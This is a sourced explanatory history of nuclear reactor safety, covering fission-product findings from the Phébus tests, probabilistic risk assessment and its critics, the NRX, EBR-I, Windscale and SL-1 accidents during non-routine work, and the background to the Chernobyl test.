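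The fuel collapsed at temperatures far below what specialists had expected, according to *The objectives of the Phebus FP experimental programme and main findings*. NRC's *Findings and Use of Results from Phébus-FP Tests* explains that caesium left the fuel mainly as caesium molybdate, not the more volatile caesium hydroxide that accident studies had assumed, so more of it should settle inside the cooling system. The tests raised estimates of tellurium release. Only about 3% of the tellurium had escaped from the 1985 PBF bundle, and researchers thought unreacted cladding would trap it, but a large share escaped in Phébus.

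Iodine caused the most trouble. Specialists had expected iodine particles to settle and dissolve in the pool of water at the bottom of the containment. They thought iodine could then return to the air as gas only from that pool, and that little would do so if the water was kept alkaline. In Phébus, the concentration of iodine gas fell at first as predicted, but then stayed constant for up to four days, whether the water was acidic or alkaline. When the team warmed the pool so that water evaporated, the iodine in the air decreased, whereas it would have increased if the pool were the source.

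The researchers suspected that the paint on metal surfaces inside the containment was releasing iodine gas. In separate tests, they let iodine soak into painted samples and exposed them to radiation. The paint gave off iodine gas until the radiation stopped. In the air, radiation and heat turn the gas into particles 0.01 to 0.1 micrometres across, which are hard to filter. The particles settle on wet paint, which then releases iodine gas again.

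This explanation is well supported because experiments reproduced each step separately. The amount of iodine that would remain in the air of a real containment is less certain. NRC acknowledges that the Phébus containment was not scaled for its chemistry. It differed from a real one in its surface-to-volume ratio and its paint, and it had no burning or decomposing cables whose vapours could react with iodine. *Thematic network for a Phebus FPT1 international standard problem* reports that codes calculated the settling of particles in the containment well but had difficulty with iodine, especially its organic forms.

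Even the chemical form in which iodine travels varies between tests. The chemistry of the PBF bundle favoured caesium iodide. In LP-FP-2, control rods burst at low pressure and sprayed silver onto the fuel, and the evidence pointed to silver iodide. In three Phébus tests, cadmium iodide seemed to be the more common particle. A code that matches only one of these experiments could easily give wrong results for a plant with different control rods or a different pressure.

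### The evidence from Fukushima

At Fukushima Daiichi, melted fuel reached concrete. Inspections of Unit 1 have shown damage to the floor and walls of the pedestal, the concrete structure under the reactor vessel. Several computer reconstructions had predicted such damage. But the inspections have found no sign of the unlimited erosion that some calculations produced, and specialists were still examining this discrepancy in 2024. *Key findings and remaining questions in the areas of core-concrete interaction* links the renewed interest in Argonne's concrete experiments to the accident.

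Concrete also affected what escaped at Fukushima. According to The Mainichi's *Radioactive cesium from 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster spread over wide area* (2026), a Japanese and Taiwanese research team traced glassy particles a few micrometres across that carried caesium over much of Fukushima Prefecture. The particles formed when components of melted concrete enclosed radioactive material, and they barely dissolve in water. Phébus had no concrete under its fuel, so it could not have produced particles this way. Its caesium findings apply to the earlier part of an accident, before the vessel fails.

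The debris itself has yielded much less. In 2019 a probe in Unit 2 could grip and move some deposits but not others (Marcus, *A telescoping robot retrieves fuel debris*, 2026). The material contains both fuel and melted structural parts, as expected from the experiments. By October 2026 the plant's owner, TEPCO, had removed about 0.9 grams in two rounds (Jiji Press, *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor*, 2026). The three melted reactors are usually estimated to contain 880 tonnes. Such small samples from one place cannot show the average composition of the debris or how its layers formed. TEPCO began a new survey of Unit 2 with a robotic arm in October 2026 and expects to collect several more grams from 2027.

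## Estimating accident probabilities that cannot be measured

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely a plant is to have a core melt, because none of the experiments described so far measures this. They break a very rare accident down into more common failures whose rates they can measure, such as a pump failing to start, and combine those rates.

### Fault trees and event trees

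An event tree begins with an initiating event, such as a broken pipe or a power cut. It branches at each safety system that should respond, with one branch for success and one for failure. Each path is an accident sequence, and some sequences end with a damaged core. The analyst estimates how often a sequence will occur by multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each branch along the path.

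Analysts estimate those branch probabilities with fault trees. The analyst starts with the failure of a system and works backwards through its possible causes. If any one cause is enough, the analyst joins them with an OR gate and adds their probabilities, which is a good approximation when all are small. If all the causes must happen together, the analyst joins them with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities, which is correct only if the failures are independent.

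Take an imaginary plant that loses outside power once in 20 years. Either of two steam-driven pumps can then keep the core cool. If both fail, a diesel generator can run a separate cooling system. Each pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, and the diesel once in 50. With independent failures, the frequency of core damage is

0.05 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 10⁻⁹ per year

or once in a billion years. But the two pumps have the same design and the same maintenance crew, and perhaps stand in the same room. A common-cause failure happens when one shared cause disables two or more components at about the same time. From American operating records, Ma and Kvarfordt (2021), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, put the shared fraction for a typical pair at about 2%. The chance of losing both pumps to a shared cause is then 0.02 × 0.001, or 0.00002, which is 20 times the chance of two independent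 failures. Adding the two gives

0.05 × 0.000021 × 0.02 = 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ per year

Some causes, such as a flood, can also reach equipment of a different kind. Suppose that one in ten of the shared pump failures disables the diesel too:

0.05 × (0.000002 + 0.000019 × 0.02) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per year

| Assumption | Core damage about once in |
|---|---|
| All failures are independent | 1 billion years |
| A shared cause can disable both pumps | 48 million years |
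| The same cause sometimes disables the diesel | 8 million years |
| All the cooling needs electricity from the diesel | 1,000 years |

The last row describes a plant with electric pumps, where the diesel's failure alone is enough to stop both pumps. A fault tree shows this kind of dependency clearly because the diesel appears under both pumps. Shared manufacturing defects and floods do not appear on the wiring diagram, so analysts have to add them from data or judgement.

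Common causes also limit the value of extra equipment. Ma and Kvarfordt put the shared fraction for all three components in a group of three at about 0.5%. A third identical pump would therefore reduce the probability of a shared failure by a factor of about four, whereas the calculation that assumes independent failures gives a factor of 1,000. The fraction varies with the equipment. For a pair of the moving screens that keep debris out of cooling-water intakes, it reaches 15% when extreme conditions clog them.

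A dispute over scrams, or emergency shutdowns, showed how much these assumptions matter. In 1969 a consultant to the AEC estimated that automatic shutdown would fail about once in 1,000 demands, allowing for electrical fires and manufacturing defects. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. General Electric put the chance of an ordinary disturbance followed by a failed scram at less than one in 400 trillion. According to the American Nuclear Society, the AEC's Stephen Hanauer told his superiors that General Electric was using "fake probabilities".

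### A disaster estimate without a probability

In 1957 the AEC published *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known as WASH-740, which described the worst accidents at a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat. If both the emergency cooling and the containment failed, the accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of damage (Time). The AEC had no comparable calculation of how likely this was. It polled experts, reported a chance of around one in a million per reactor-year, and admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude".

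A 1965 update estimated worse consequences, with perhaps 45,000 deaths, because reactors had become larger. Its probability estimates varied so widely that the AEC's regulatory staff considered them useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

Bell Labs devised fault trees in 1962 for the American ballistic missile programme. Reactor engineers adopted them mostly to compare designs, because they did not trust the overall accident probabilities that the method produced. By 1972, with its emergency cooling rules under attack, the AEC wanted such a figure, so it hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to calculate the probability and consequences of major accidents. Its general manager hoped the new study would supersede WASH-740. Hanauer was less confident and asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

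### The Reactor Safety Study

Over three years, Rasmussen's team of about 60 people analysed one pressurised-water and one boiling-water plant in detail and applied the results to a future fleet of 100 reactors. The final report, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975), estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for the whole fleet.

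This estimate was about 50 times the customary figure of one in a million, which Rasmussen had endorsed in 1973 before doing much fault-tree work. The main contributors were small breaks, human errors and common-cause failures, rather than the huge pipe breaks that had dominated the cooling hearings.

The team expected a typical core melt to kill nobody in the short term. They put the chance of 100 or more early deaths at one in 10 million per reactor-year, and the chance of their worst case, 3,300 early deaths, at about one in a billion. The executive summary compared these risks with those of other hazards and concluded that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor was. It put the uncertainty in the probabilities at a factor of five in either direction.

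The charts behind these comparisons counted only early deaths. The Canadian campaign group CCNR points out that the worst case also included 45,000 fatal cancers over the following decades. Gruss's *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report* describes a 1974 analysis of the draft by Henry Kendall and Sidney Moglewer, which put the risk more than 400 times higher. James MacKenzie, who chaired the Union of Concerned Scientists, said the study's techniques had already proved unreliable for estimating accident probabilities in the aerospace industry.

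### What the Lewis panel accepted and rejected

In 1977 the NRC, which had taken over regulation from the AEC, asked seven specialists, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain that the true uncertainty was larger than the study claimed, but could not say by how much.

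Their reasons were sparse data, faulty statistics and a weak treatment of failures with a common cause. They also doubted the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. Some other errors made the risk look too high. The team had given operators no credit for improvising, although the crew at Browns Ferry in Alabama had improvised in 1975, when a fire burned through the control cables.

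Better data could not make the analysis complete. Nobody can list every path to an accident, so an analyst can at most show that the missing paths probably matter little. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a core-melt rate well below what operating experience had already shown. Lewis later said on television that he thought Rasmussen agreed that the uncertainty had been understated (The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*).

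In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable. The policy statement still supported wider use of the method. Lewis (1979), an NRC lawyer and not the Lewis who chaired the panel, sent the statement to licensing judges.

### Three Mile Island changes the verdict

Ten weeks later, a stuck valve and a series of human errors melted part of the core at Three Mile Island. WASH-1400 had ranked small losses of coolant and operator mistakes among the largest risks. Lewis and colleagues had complained six months before the accident that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this ranking. WASH-1400's reputation recovered, and the NRC began applying its findings.

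The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island supported the Reactor Safety Study's ranking of possible accidents much better than its estimate of how often a core would melt. American commercial reactors had run for only about 450 reactor-years by then. At the study's estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt in that time was about 2%. At the top of its range, one in 4,000, the chance was about 11%. One accident is too few to establish a rate, but this one made it harder to argue that the estimate was too pessimistic.

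*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, from the industry's Electric Power Research Institute, maintained that the Reactor Safety Study was probably pessimistic and, at worst, too optimistic by a factor of less than four. A journal paper, *WASH-1400* (1981), tested the study's core-melt estimate against the record of American light-water reactors, then of all the world's light-water reactors, and finally of those plus the US Navy's reactors, and concluded that the estimate could not be too low. Adding naval reactors greatly lengthens the record, but they are smaller than power reactors and run under military discipline, so their clean record is weak evidence about commercial plants.

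### NUREG-1150 and accidents that almost happened

The NRC's main successor to the study was NUREG-1150, published in final form in 1990. It covered five plants, used expert panels where data were lacking, and gave a distribution for each result instead of a single number. In June 1989, the NRC appointed a committee of American and foreign specialists to check its methods and conclusions.

The average estimates for accidents starting inside the plant ranged from about 4 core melts per million reactor-years at Grand Gulf in Mississippi to 340 at Zion in Illinois, so one figure could not describe all plants. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, the estimate for such accidents was about 4.5 per million, but fires added about 20. Earthquakes added either 3 or 77, depending on which of two expert studies of the local hazard the analysts used. These results supported the Lewis panel's doubts about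 leaving out fires and earthquakes.

Precursor analysis makes more use of real events. A precursor is an incident in which some of the failures needed for a core melt have happened. Analysts take those failures as given and calculate the chance that the remaining defences would have failed too. If the imaginary plant lost outside power and then both pumps, only the diesel would be left. The event would count as 0.02 of an accident, or about 0.11 if the cause might also have stopped the diesel. Analysts can add up these fractions and divide by the reactor-years to estimate an accident rate without waiting for a core to melt.

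In 1982 Minarick and Kukielka, working for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, found 169 precursors in American records for 1969 to 1979. They estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 severe core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, at least 30 times the rate in WASH-1400. Three events accounted for most of the estimate: Three Mile Island, the Browns Ferry fire and a 1978 failure of instrument power at Rancho Seco in California. Industry reviewers replied that the analysts had underestimated operators' ability to recover from such events.

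The NRC has continued the programme. One of the most serious later cases was at Davis-Besse in Ohio in 2002, where leaking boric acid had eaten through the reactor vessel's steel lid and left only its thin lining to hold the pressure. The NRC put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000. Precursors can reveal initiating events missing from the models, but the rest of each calculation still uses the model's branches. If those branches omit a common cause of several failures, the estimated probability will be too low.

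### Which accidents should count?

The accident rate over the world's 20,551 reactor-years depends on what counts as an accident:

| Accidents counted | Number | Average: one per |
|---|---|---|
| Each core melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi | 5 | 4,100 reactor-years |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 6,900 reactor-years |
| Three Mile Island and Fukushima only | 2 | About 10,000 reactor-years |
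| All five cores, plus partial melts at Fermi 1, Lucens and Saint-Laurent (twice) | 9 | 2,300 reactor-years |

All these figures are uncertain because accidents are so few. With three independent accidents, the 95% interval runs from about one per 2,300 reactor-years to one per 33,000, which includes WASH-1400's estimate of one in 20,000. If that estimate had been the true average for the world's reactors, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 9%. At one in 100,000, a rate that designers of newer plants often claim to beat, the chance would have been about one in 800. The average over the whole period is therefore very unlikely to have been that low, though the rate at some plants today may be.

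Defenders of low estimates object that most of these accidents are a poor guide to the risk at current plants. No Western power station shared Chernobyl's design. Owners and regulators changed equipment and training after Three Mile Island, and added portable pumps and generators after Fukushima. Equipment records provide some evidence of improvement. Ma and Kvarfordt count about 33 common-cause events a year at American plants from 1997 to 2001, and about 3 a year from 2017 to 2020. But most of these were partial failures of pumps, valves and screens, so the decline is weak evidence about the risk from rare floods and earthquakes.

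Analysts who leave out old accidents to match the record more closely to today's plants must also leave out the old reactor-years, so they have less evidence about the accident rate. Reactors have run for roughly 6,000 reactor-years since Fukushima without a core melt. By the rule of three, that record rules out only rates above one accident in 2,000 reactor-years.

### The sceptics and the search for weak points

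*Disowning Fukushima* (2014), by the sociologist John Downer, identifies four arguments that experts used to protect confidence in reactor risk assessment after the 2011 accident: that the assessments had not really failed, that one plant's failure did not bear on others, that people had broken the rules, and that engineers had now fixed the flaws. Any of these may be right in a particular case, but Downer worries that together they can keep almost any accident from counting against the method.

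In *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer argues that tests and calculations cannot establish extreme reliability in either reactors or airliners. He says aircraft makers achieve it by changing designs slowly, flying them for enormous numbers of hours and investigating the failures. Reactors are too few and too varied for the same process, and society cannot accept many reactor accidents as lessons. His argument is strong against a claim of one core melt in a million reactor-years, but weaker against using fault trees to compare two pump arrangements, because many component failures happen often enough to be counted.

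Practitioners reply that the method's main value is in finding weak points. Lewis and colleagues had recommended using it to trace accident sequences even where data were poor, without pressure to put numbers on everything. At Zion, for example, most of the estimated risk came from one water system that cooled both the seals of the main coolant pumps and the emergency pumps. If that system failed, the seals could leak and the pumps needed to replace the lost water could overheat. The plant's owner agreed to provide backup cooling, which would reduce the risk whether the true frequency was 340 per million or a tenth of that.

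Errors that affect every accident sequence equally do not change the ranking, which is a good defence of the method. But the ranking leaves out any sequence that the study omitted. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami disabled diesel generators, switchgear and batteries together. Earlier risk studies of the plant had concentrated on failures that began inside it, so they could not have ranked that sequence first.

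### Risk estimates in current regulation

American regulators now use the method alongside fixed engineering rules. When the owner of an operating plant wants to change its licence, an increase in core damage frequency of less than one in a million per year counts as very small under NRC guidance. The NRC generally allows larger increases, up to one in 100,000 per year, only if the plant's total core damage frequency is below one in 10,000 per year. Owners can also use risk estimates to choose which pipes to inspect and how often (NRC). These decisions depend heavily on the difference between two calculations for the same plant, and that difference is usually more trustworthy than the totals.

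Under the older Part 52 rules, applicants for a standard design certificate must describe the design's risk assessment and its results, according to NRC guidance. In March 2026 the NRC finalised Part 53, a new framework for advanced reactors (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). The framework is voluntary (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026) and took effect on 29 April (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*).

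Part 53 gives risk analysis a larger role in reactor design. Under eCFR's *Analysis requirements*, applicants must use a probabilistic risk assessment, "other systematic risk evaluations" or a combination of them. Designers use the results to help decide which accidents to analyse, which equipment has to meet the strictest standards and whether the layers of protection are adequate. The owner must update the analysis at least every five years while the plant operates.

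Under the rule, applicants cannot use a low probability to replace the older kind of safety case. They must still analyse a set of design-basis accidents using cautious assumptions, relying only on safety-grade equipment and approved human actions. They must also use analysis, test programmes, prototypes, operating experience or a combination of these to show that each safety feature works (eCFR).

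## Accidents during tests, maintenance and other non-routine work

Most early risk assessments assumed that a plant was running normally at power when an accident began, but four of the best-known accidents of the industry's first decade began during non-routine work. One reactor was being prepared for a measurement, another was undergoing a test, a third was having its graphite heated, and a fourth was being reassembled after maintenance.

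### NRX, 1952: the rods that had not dropped

NRX, at Chalk River in Ontario, was a 30-megawatt research reactor that used heavy water to slow its neutrons and ordinary water to cool its fuel. On 12 December 1952, its staff were preparing to compare old and fresh uranium rods at very low power. The fuel would produce little heat, so they had connected some rods to temporary hoses that carried less water and were cooling another with air.

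Twelve shut-off rods could hold the reactor below critical, and seven were enough for any approved load of fuel. Compressed air drove them into the core, and gravity was the backup. An interlock was supposed to stop the first bank of four from rising unless the other eight were fully down. Lewis (1953), in *The Accident to the NRX Reactor on December 12, 1952*, reports that it was out of use because its switches were faulty and liable to flood. The operating supervisor had accepted the added responsibility. (This Lewis directed research at Chalk River and had no part in the later dispute over the Reactor Safety Study.)

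An operator in the basement opened the wrong valves, and at least three rods rose. Red lights in the control room alerted the supervisor, who went down and corrected the valves. The red lights went out, so he assumed the rods had dropped all the way, but two or three had dropped only far enough to turn off the lights. Green lights were meant to show which rods were fully down, but Henderson, Johnson and Tunnicliffe (1953) describe them as unreliable in *An Investigation of Some of the Circumstances Pertinent to the Accident*.

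The supervisor then telephoned his assistant and told him to press buttons 4 and 1, when he meant 4 and 3. Button 1 raised the first bank. The assistant had to put down the phone to reach both buttons, so the supervisor could not call him back. Button 3 would have helped to seal the air valves, and without it the compressed air leaked away.

Henderson and colleagues calculated that the reactor would have been 36 milli-k below critical with every rod down (one milli-k is a reactivity of 0.001). With three rods out, the margin was only 24.5. The first bank was worth about 30, so raising it gave

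expected reactivity: −36 + 30 = −6 milli-k

actual reactivity: −24.5 + 30 = +5.5 milli-k

Power doubled about every two seconds. After 20 seconds the assistant tried to drop the bank, but only one of its four rods entered the core, taking a minute and a half. At about 17 megawatts, water boiled in the fuel rods with temporary cooling. Ordinary water absorbed neutrons in NRX, so losing it added roughly 2.5 milli-k of reactivity. The staff stopped the reaction by draining the heavy water, 44 seconds after the button was pressed. Power had peaked at between 60 and 90 megawatts.

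Some of the uranium melted, and about a million gallons of contaminated water collected in the basement. *The CR Accident in 1952* (Cross, 1980) suggests that the same surge might have caused no trouble under normal cooling.

Sensitive detectors installed for the experiment did record a warning rise in power before anyone pressed the button, but their pens moved only a few millimetres, and investigators worked out what it meant afterwards. A shut-down reactor still has a very low power level, which is inversely proportional to its margin below critical, so cutting the margin from 36 to 24.5 should raise that level by nearly half.

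Lewis suggested keeping the first bank of rods raised during such preparations, ready to drop. The basement mistake would then have made the reactor critical while four rods were still available to stop it. He was wary of simply adding safety devices, because they might complicate the operators' work enough to cause a different accident.

### EBR-I, 1955: a test that depended on a fast scram

EBR-I, the small Idaho reactor that preceded EBR-II, had a core about the size of a football, cooled by a liquid sodium-potassium alloy. Under some conditions the reactor's reactivity increased when the fuel got hotter, and Walter Zinn's team at Argonne wanted to know why. They planned to heat the fuel to 500 °C with the coolant pumps off. Zinn warned the AEC that the core could melt if the scram was not timed perfectly.

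Zinn's team disconnected the automatic trip that responded to a short reactor period but left two power trips in service, set well above normal operating power. Idaho National Laboratory's less exact account is that Zinn disconnected the automatic scrams. The team had run a similar test before and stopped it in time, but its recorders had been too slow to relate reactivity to temperature.

On 29 November the test started at about 11 watts, with a period of about 60 seconds. As the fuel warmed, the period shortened. Twenty seconds before the scram, it was about 18 seconds, and four seconds before, it was about 5 seconds. By the scram, power was doubling in less than a second.

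The plan was to shut the reactor down when its power reached 1,500 kilowatts or was doubling every second. An assistant misunderstood the order and used the slow-moving control rods instead of the faster shutdown device. Power briefly stopped rising, then rose again because the fuel, as it heated up, added back most of the reactivity that the rods had removed. The operator then pressed the right button, which dropped the uranium blanket surrounding the core. The delay was two seconds according to the laboratory's history, but it appears from the power trace to have been about one.

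The fast thermocouple had apparently shorted out before the test and never showed more than about 200 °C, but later calculations put the hottest fuel at about 1,130 °C. Kittel, Novick and Buchanan reported in *The EBR-I Meltdown* that 40 to 50% of the core had melted. Staff evacuated the building, and none received a significant dose of radiation.

*Stability of EBR-I, Marks I to III* (Smith et al., 1961) traced the extra reactivity to fuel rods that bowed inward as they heated, bringing the uranium closer together. In normal operation, a slower but larger negative feedback outweighed this effect and kept the reactor stable. That feedback depended on coolant carrying heat to the structure above the core, so stopping the flow removed it.

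Argonne's next core had ribs that held the rods apart, and it was extremely stable. That supports the bowing explanation, but the designers had also removed the perforated plate they blamed for the slow feedback, so the stability can't be attributed to the ribs alone. When they later removed the ribs to study bowing, they had difficulty producing a large effect.

### Windscale, 1957: heating the graphite again

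The two Windscale reactors in north-west England made plutonium for weapons. Each was a large block of graphite with channels for uranium fuel, and fans blew air through it for cooling. Neutrons knock carbon atoms in graphite out of place, which stores energy that the graphite can later release suddenly as heat. Operators periodically annealed the graphite to prevent an uncontrolled release. They turned off the main fans, ran the reactor at low power to warm the block, and let the release of stored energy spread through it.

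The operators began such an anneal on 7 October 1957. The next morning many temperatures were falling, so they concluded that the release was dying out and heated the reactor a second time. But the thermocouples were where the fuel was hottest in normal operation, and the hottest places during an anneal were elsewhere. Some graphite readings were also still rising.

By 10 October, temperatures in part of the core were climbing when they should have been levelling off. The American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025) highlights channel 2053, where operators had noticed an early rise. They increased the air flow to cool the core, but the air also fed a fire they did not yet know about. Radioactivity in the chimney suggested a burst fuel can, but the equipment for locating one had jammed. That afternoon, workers opened a channel and saw red-hot fuel.

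Workers pushed fuel out of the channels around the fire to make a firebreak and tried carbon dioxide, which failed. On 11 October they poured in water despite the risk of an explosion. They then shut off the air, and the fire went out.

William Penney's committee of inquiry sat for nine days and interviewed 37 people. Its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* concluded that the second heating was too soon and too rapid, and probably burst one or more fuel cans. The operators had no detailed manual for annealing. Another suspected cause was a cartridge of lithium and magnesium, which the reactor also held for making tritium. The fire destroyed much of the evidence that could have identified the cause.

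The filters on top of the chimneys, which engineers had mocked as "Cockcroft's follies", caught much of the radioactive dust, though iodine gas passed through more easily. The authorities banned milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. Thompson and Beckerley judged in *The Technology of Nuclear Reactor Safety* (1964) that the fire had not seriously affected public health. Later estimates of 100 to 240 eventual cancers suggest this was too confident, although so few cases would be impossible to detect in health records.

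### SL-1, 1961: one control rod

SL-1 was a small boiling-water reactor in Idaho, a prototype for powering remote Arctic bases. Military crews operated it for a contractor, Combustion Engineering, whose budget did not cover supervision on every shift. On the night of 3 January 1961, after an eleven-day shutdown, three men were alone at the plant reconnecting the control rods to their drive mechanisms. One step was to lift a rod about three inches by hand, according to *Proving the Principle*, a history of the Idaho site.

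Withdrawing the central rod alone could start the reactor. Combustion Engineering's *SL-1 Reactor Accident on January 3, 1961* (1961) calculated that, with all the other rods inserted, the core would become critical with this rod 17.3 inches out and prompt critical at 19.5 inches. A disconnected rod rested almost four inches lower, so someone would have had to lift it about 23 inches to make the core prompt critical. Only about the last two inches of that lift would have taken the reactor from barely critical to a state that no scram could stop.

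Scratches inside a crushed guide tube showed that the rod had come out 26¼ inches, according to Idaho National Laboratory. Power peaked at nearly 20,000 megawatts in a pulse lasting about 4 milliseconds (Atomic Insights' *Accident Consequences*). General Electric's *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation, May 1961 thru July 1962* put the energy release at 130 megawatt-seconds, almost the same as in the last BORAX-I test. Water slammed upward into the lid at pressures of up to 10,000 psi, the vessel rose about nine feet, and all three men died.

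Investigators agreed on how the rod had moved much sooner than they agreed on why. Atomic Insights' *What Caused the SL-1 Accident?* reports that they ruled out an explosive charge and that the drive mechanisms could not have moved a rod fast enough. Volunteers lifted a weighted rod in a mock-up to see whether a person could move it fast enough. In 1962 General Electric's investigators concluded that only lifting the rod by hand fitted the evidence.

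One explanation is that the central rod stuck, someone pulled hard, and it came free. Rods had stuck in 13% of scrams and drop tests in the last month of operation, up from 2.5% before. But the central rod had the best record, with one brief hesitation in 130 scrams over six months. Combustion Engineering also blamed the sticking mostly on the drive mechanisms, which the crew had not finished reassembling. However, those figures describe falling rods, so they are weak evidence of how a rod would behave when lifted by hand.

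Alternatively, a crew member may have been moving the rod up and down to free it, or may have misjudged the distance. There were rumours of murder or suicide, but no good evidence for them. The SL-1 Board of Investigation's *Report of the Board of Investigation* (1961) warned that the cause might never be known, and the motive is still unknown.

The design was weak whatever the answer. Strips of neutron-absorbing boron had been corroding and falling out of the core, reducing its shutdown margin from 3.4% to 2.1% before the operators added cadmium. Paradies (2024) cites a report that blames design, maintenance and management, and accuses officials of covering this up by blaming the dead men. Combustion Engineering's own figures strongly support the first claim, but a cover-up is much harder to establish.

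Thompson and Beckerley count SL-1 as at least the third recorded accident in which someone withdrew a control rod by hand. In June 1952, the same mistake at Argonne's ZPR-I had exposed four people to radiation, and Argonne went on to design SL-1. In *Technical Review of ZPR-I Accidental Transient*, Brittan, Hasterlik and colleagues described the surge and the injuries but left out the causes and the corrective measures as "administrative matters". A designer who read only that review would not have learned how to prevent another such accident.

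### What recurs

In three of the four accidents, staff had removed a protection to make the work possible or to keep it going. They had removed the interlock at NRX, the period trip at EBR-I, and the drive mechanism at SL-1, which normally limited how fast a rod could move. Windscale fits this pattern less well, because turning off the fans was part of the annealing procedure.

More seriously, these changes interacted with an altered reactor. NRX's reduced cooling was adequate for low power, and the missing interlock mattered only if rods were out of place. Someone reviewing either change alone could reasonably have approved it, but together they allowed a power surge that the core could not withstand. At EBR-I, stopping the coolant both heated the fuel and removed the feedback that normally limited the reactor's power.

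At Windscale, NRX, EBR-I and SL-1, the staff could not directly see the quantity that mattered most. Only Windscale clearly shows the danger of placing instruments to suit normal operation. NRX had misleading indicator lights, EBR-I had a broken thermocouple, and at SL-1 the instruments were off, according to Thompson and Beckerley.

Experience with the work did not prevent these accidents either. The SL-1 crews had reassembled rod drives many times, and Windscale's operators had carried out eight earlier anneals. Not all eight had gone perfectly, and even a perfect record would have been weak evidence of safety. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, eight successes rule out only failure rates above roughly 31% per anneal.

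### How often does non-routine work end badly?

These four cases are famous because they ended badly, so they cannot show how dangerous such work usually is. Even if a thousand experiments were run harmlessly with an interlock out of service, histories of reactor accidents would not include them.

Some similar incidents ended well. At Saclay in France in March 1960, an experimenter working alone on the Alizé reactor withdrew a control rod too far. Someone had switched off the period trip by mistake. Power rose from a very low level to nearly 10 megawatts in about half a second before the Doppler effect stopped the rise. Alarms on a neighbouring reactor alerted the staff, who scrammed Alizé about 70 seconds after the peak. There was little or no damage. In 1970 the safety rods of Hanford's N Reactor failed to insert during a startup, but a backup system shut the reactor down at once (*Investigation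 of N Reactor Scram of September 30, 1970*).

Thompson and Beckerley come closest to a complete count. By 1964, nine reactor cores had been destroyed or seriously damaged, two of them deliberately. The four cores in this section are among the other seven. To turn that into a comparison of risk, one also needs f, the fraction of operating and maintenance time that reactors spent on non-routine work:

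relative accident rate = (4/3) × (1 − f)/f

| Share of time spent on non-routine work | Accident rate compared with routine work |
|---|---|
| 10% | 12 times higher |
| 25% | 4 times higher |
| 57% | The same |

Nobody recorded f, and it may have been large, since many early reactors were built for experiments. Seven accidents are also too few to give a precise ratio. The count is therefore consistent with either a large extra risk or no extra risk.

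*A Review of Criticality Accidents* (Stratton and Smith, 1989) gives another partial count, for work with fissile material outside power reactors. It describes 41 unplanned or unexpectedly large power surges, eight of them in processing plants. At least two of those eight happened during stocktaking, when staff had interrupted the usual flow of material. In one, at Oak Ridge in 1958, other staff were also remodelling the equipment. Thompson and Beckerley mention "literally thousands" of critical experiments, which suggests that few of them led to accidents, but they give no exact total.

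Risk assessments provide indirect evidence for modern plants. In French studies published in 1990, periods of shutdown or very low power accounted for about a third of the estimated core damage frequency at one type of reactor and more than half at another. Plants spend much less than half their time in those states, so the estimated risk per hour was higher than the plants' average. These estimates are better evidence than a list of famous accidents because they include accident sequences that have never happened, but they depend on the analysts' assumptions about how people behave during unusual work.

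## The Chernobyl safety test

The worst nuclear power accident in history began during a safety test. Early on 26 April 1986, staff at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine were checking a source of emergency electricity for the fourth reactor. About a minute after the test started, the reactor exploded. *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, reports that two workers died from the explosion and 28 more from radiation sickness within a few weeks. At least 5% of the radioactive core escaped, and fallout reached many parts of Europe. A United Nations committee has counted about 5,000 thyroid cancers, 15 of them fatal.

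### What the test was for

Chernobyl's designers had to plan for a burst cooling pipe combined with a loss of outside power. Some of the emergency pumps would then need electricity before the diesel generators had started. The designers proposed powering these pumps from the turbine's generator while the turbine slowed down, since the turbine is heavy enough to keep spinning for a while after its steam supply stops.

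The main source on the test is the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which specialists call INSAG-7 after the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which wrote it. It also includes two Soviet reports from 1991, one of them by a commission under the engineer Nikolai Shteynberg. That commission found that the fourth reactor went into service in December 1983 without this test, which should have been part of its commissioning. Staff had tried the test on the third reactor in 1982, but the generator could not supply suitable current for long enough. They tried again in 1984 and 1985 with modified equipment, and the 1986 test was the fourth attempt.

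Because the earlier attempts had failed for electrical reasons, the plant treated the test as an electrical one. Shteynberg's commission thought this was wrong, since the test changed the power supply to essential pumps and interfered with protection circuits. It wanted the reactor's designers and the regulator to approve such tests, but found that the national rules did not require the plant to ask them. The other Soviet report cites the plant's own procedures, which required any change affecting nuclear safety to go to the regulator, though it was debatable whether a test of this kind counted as such a change.

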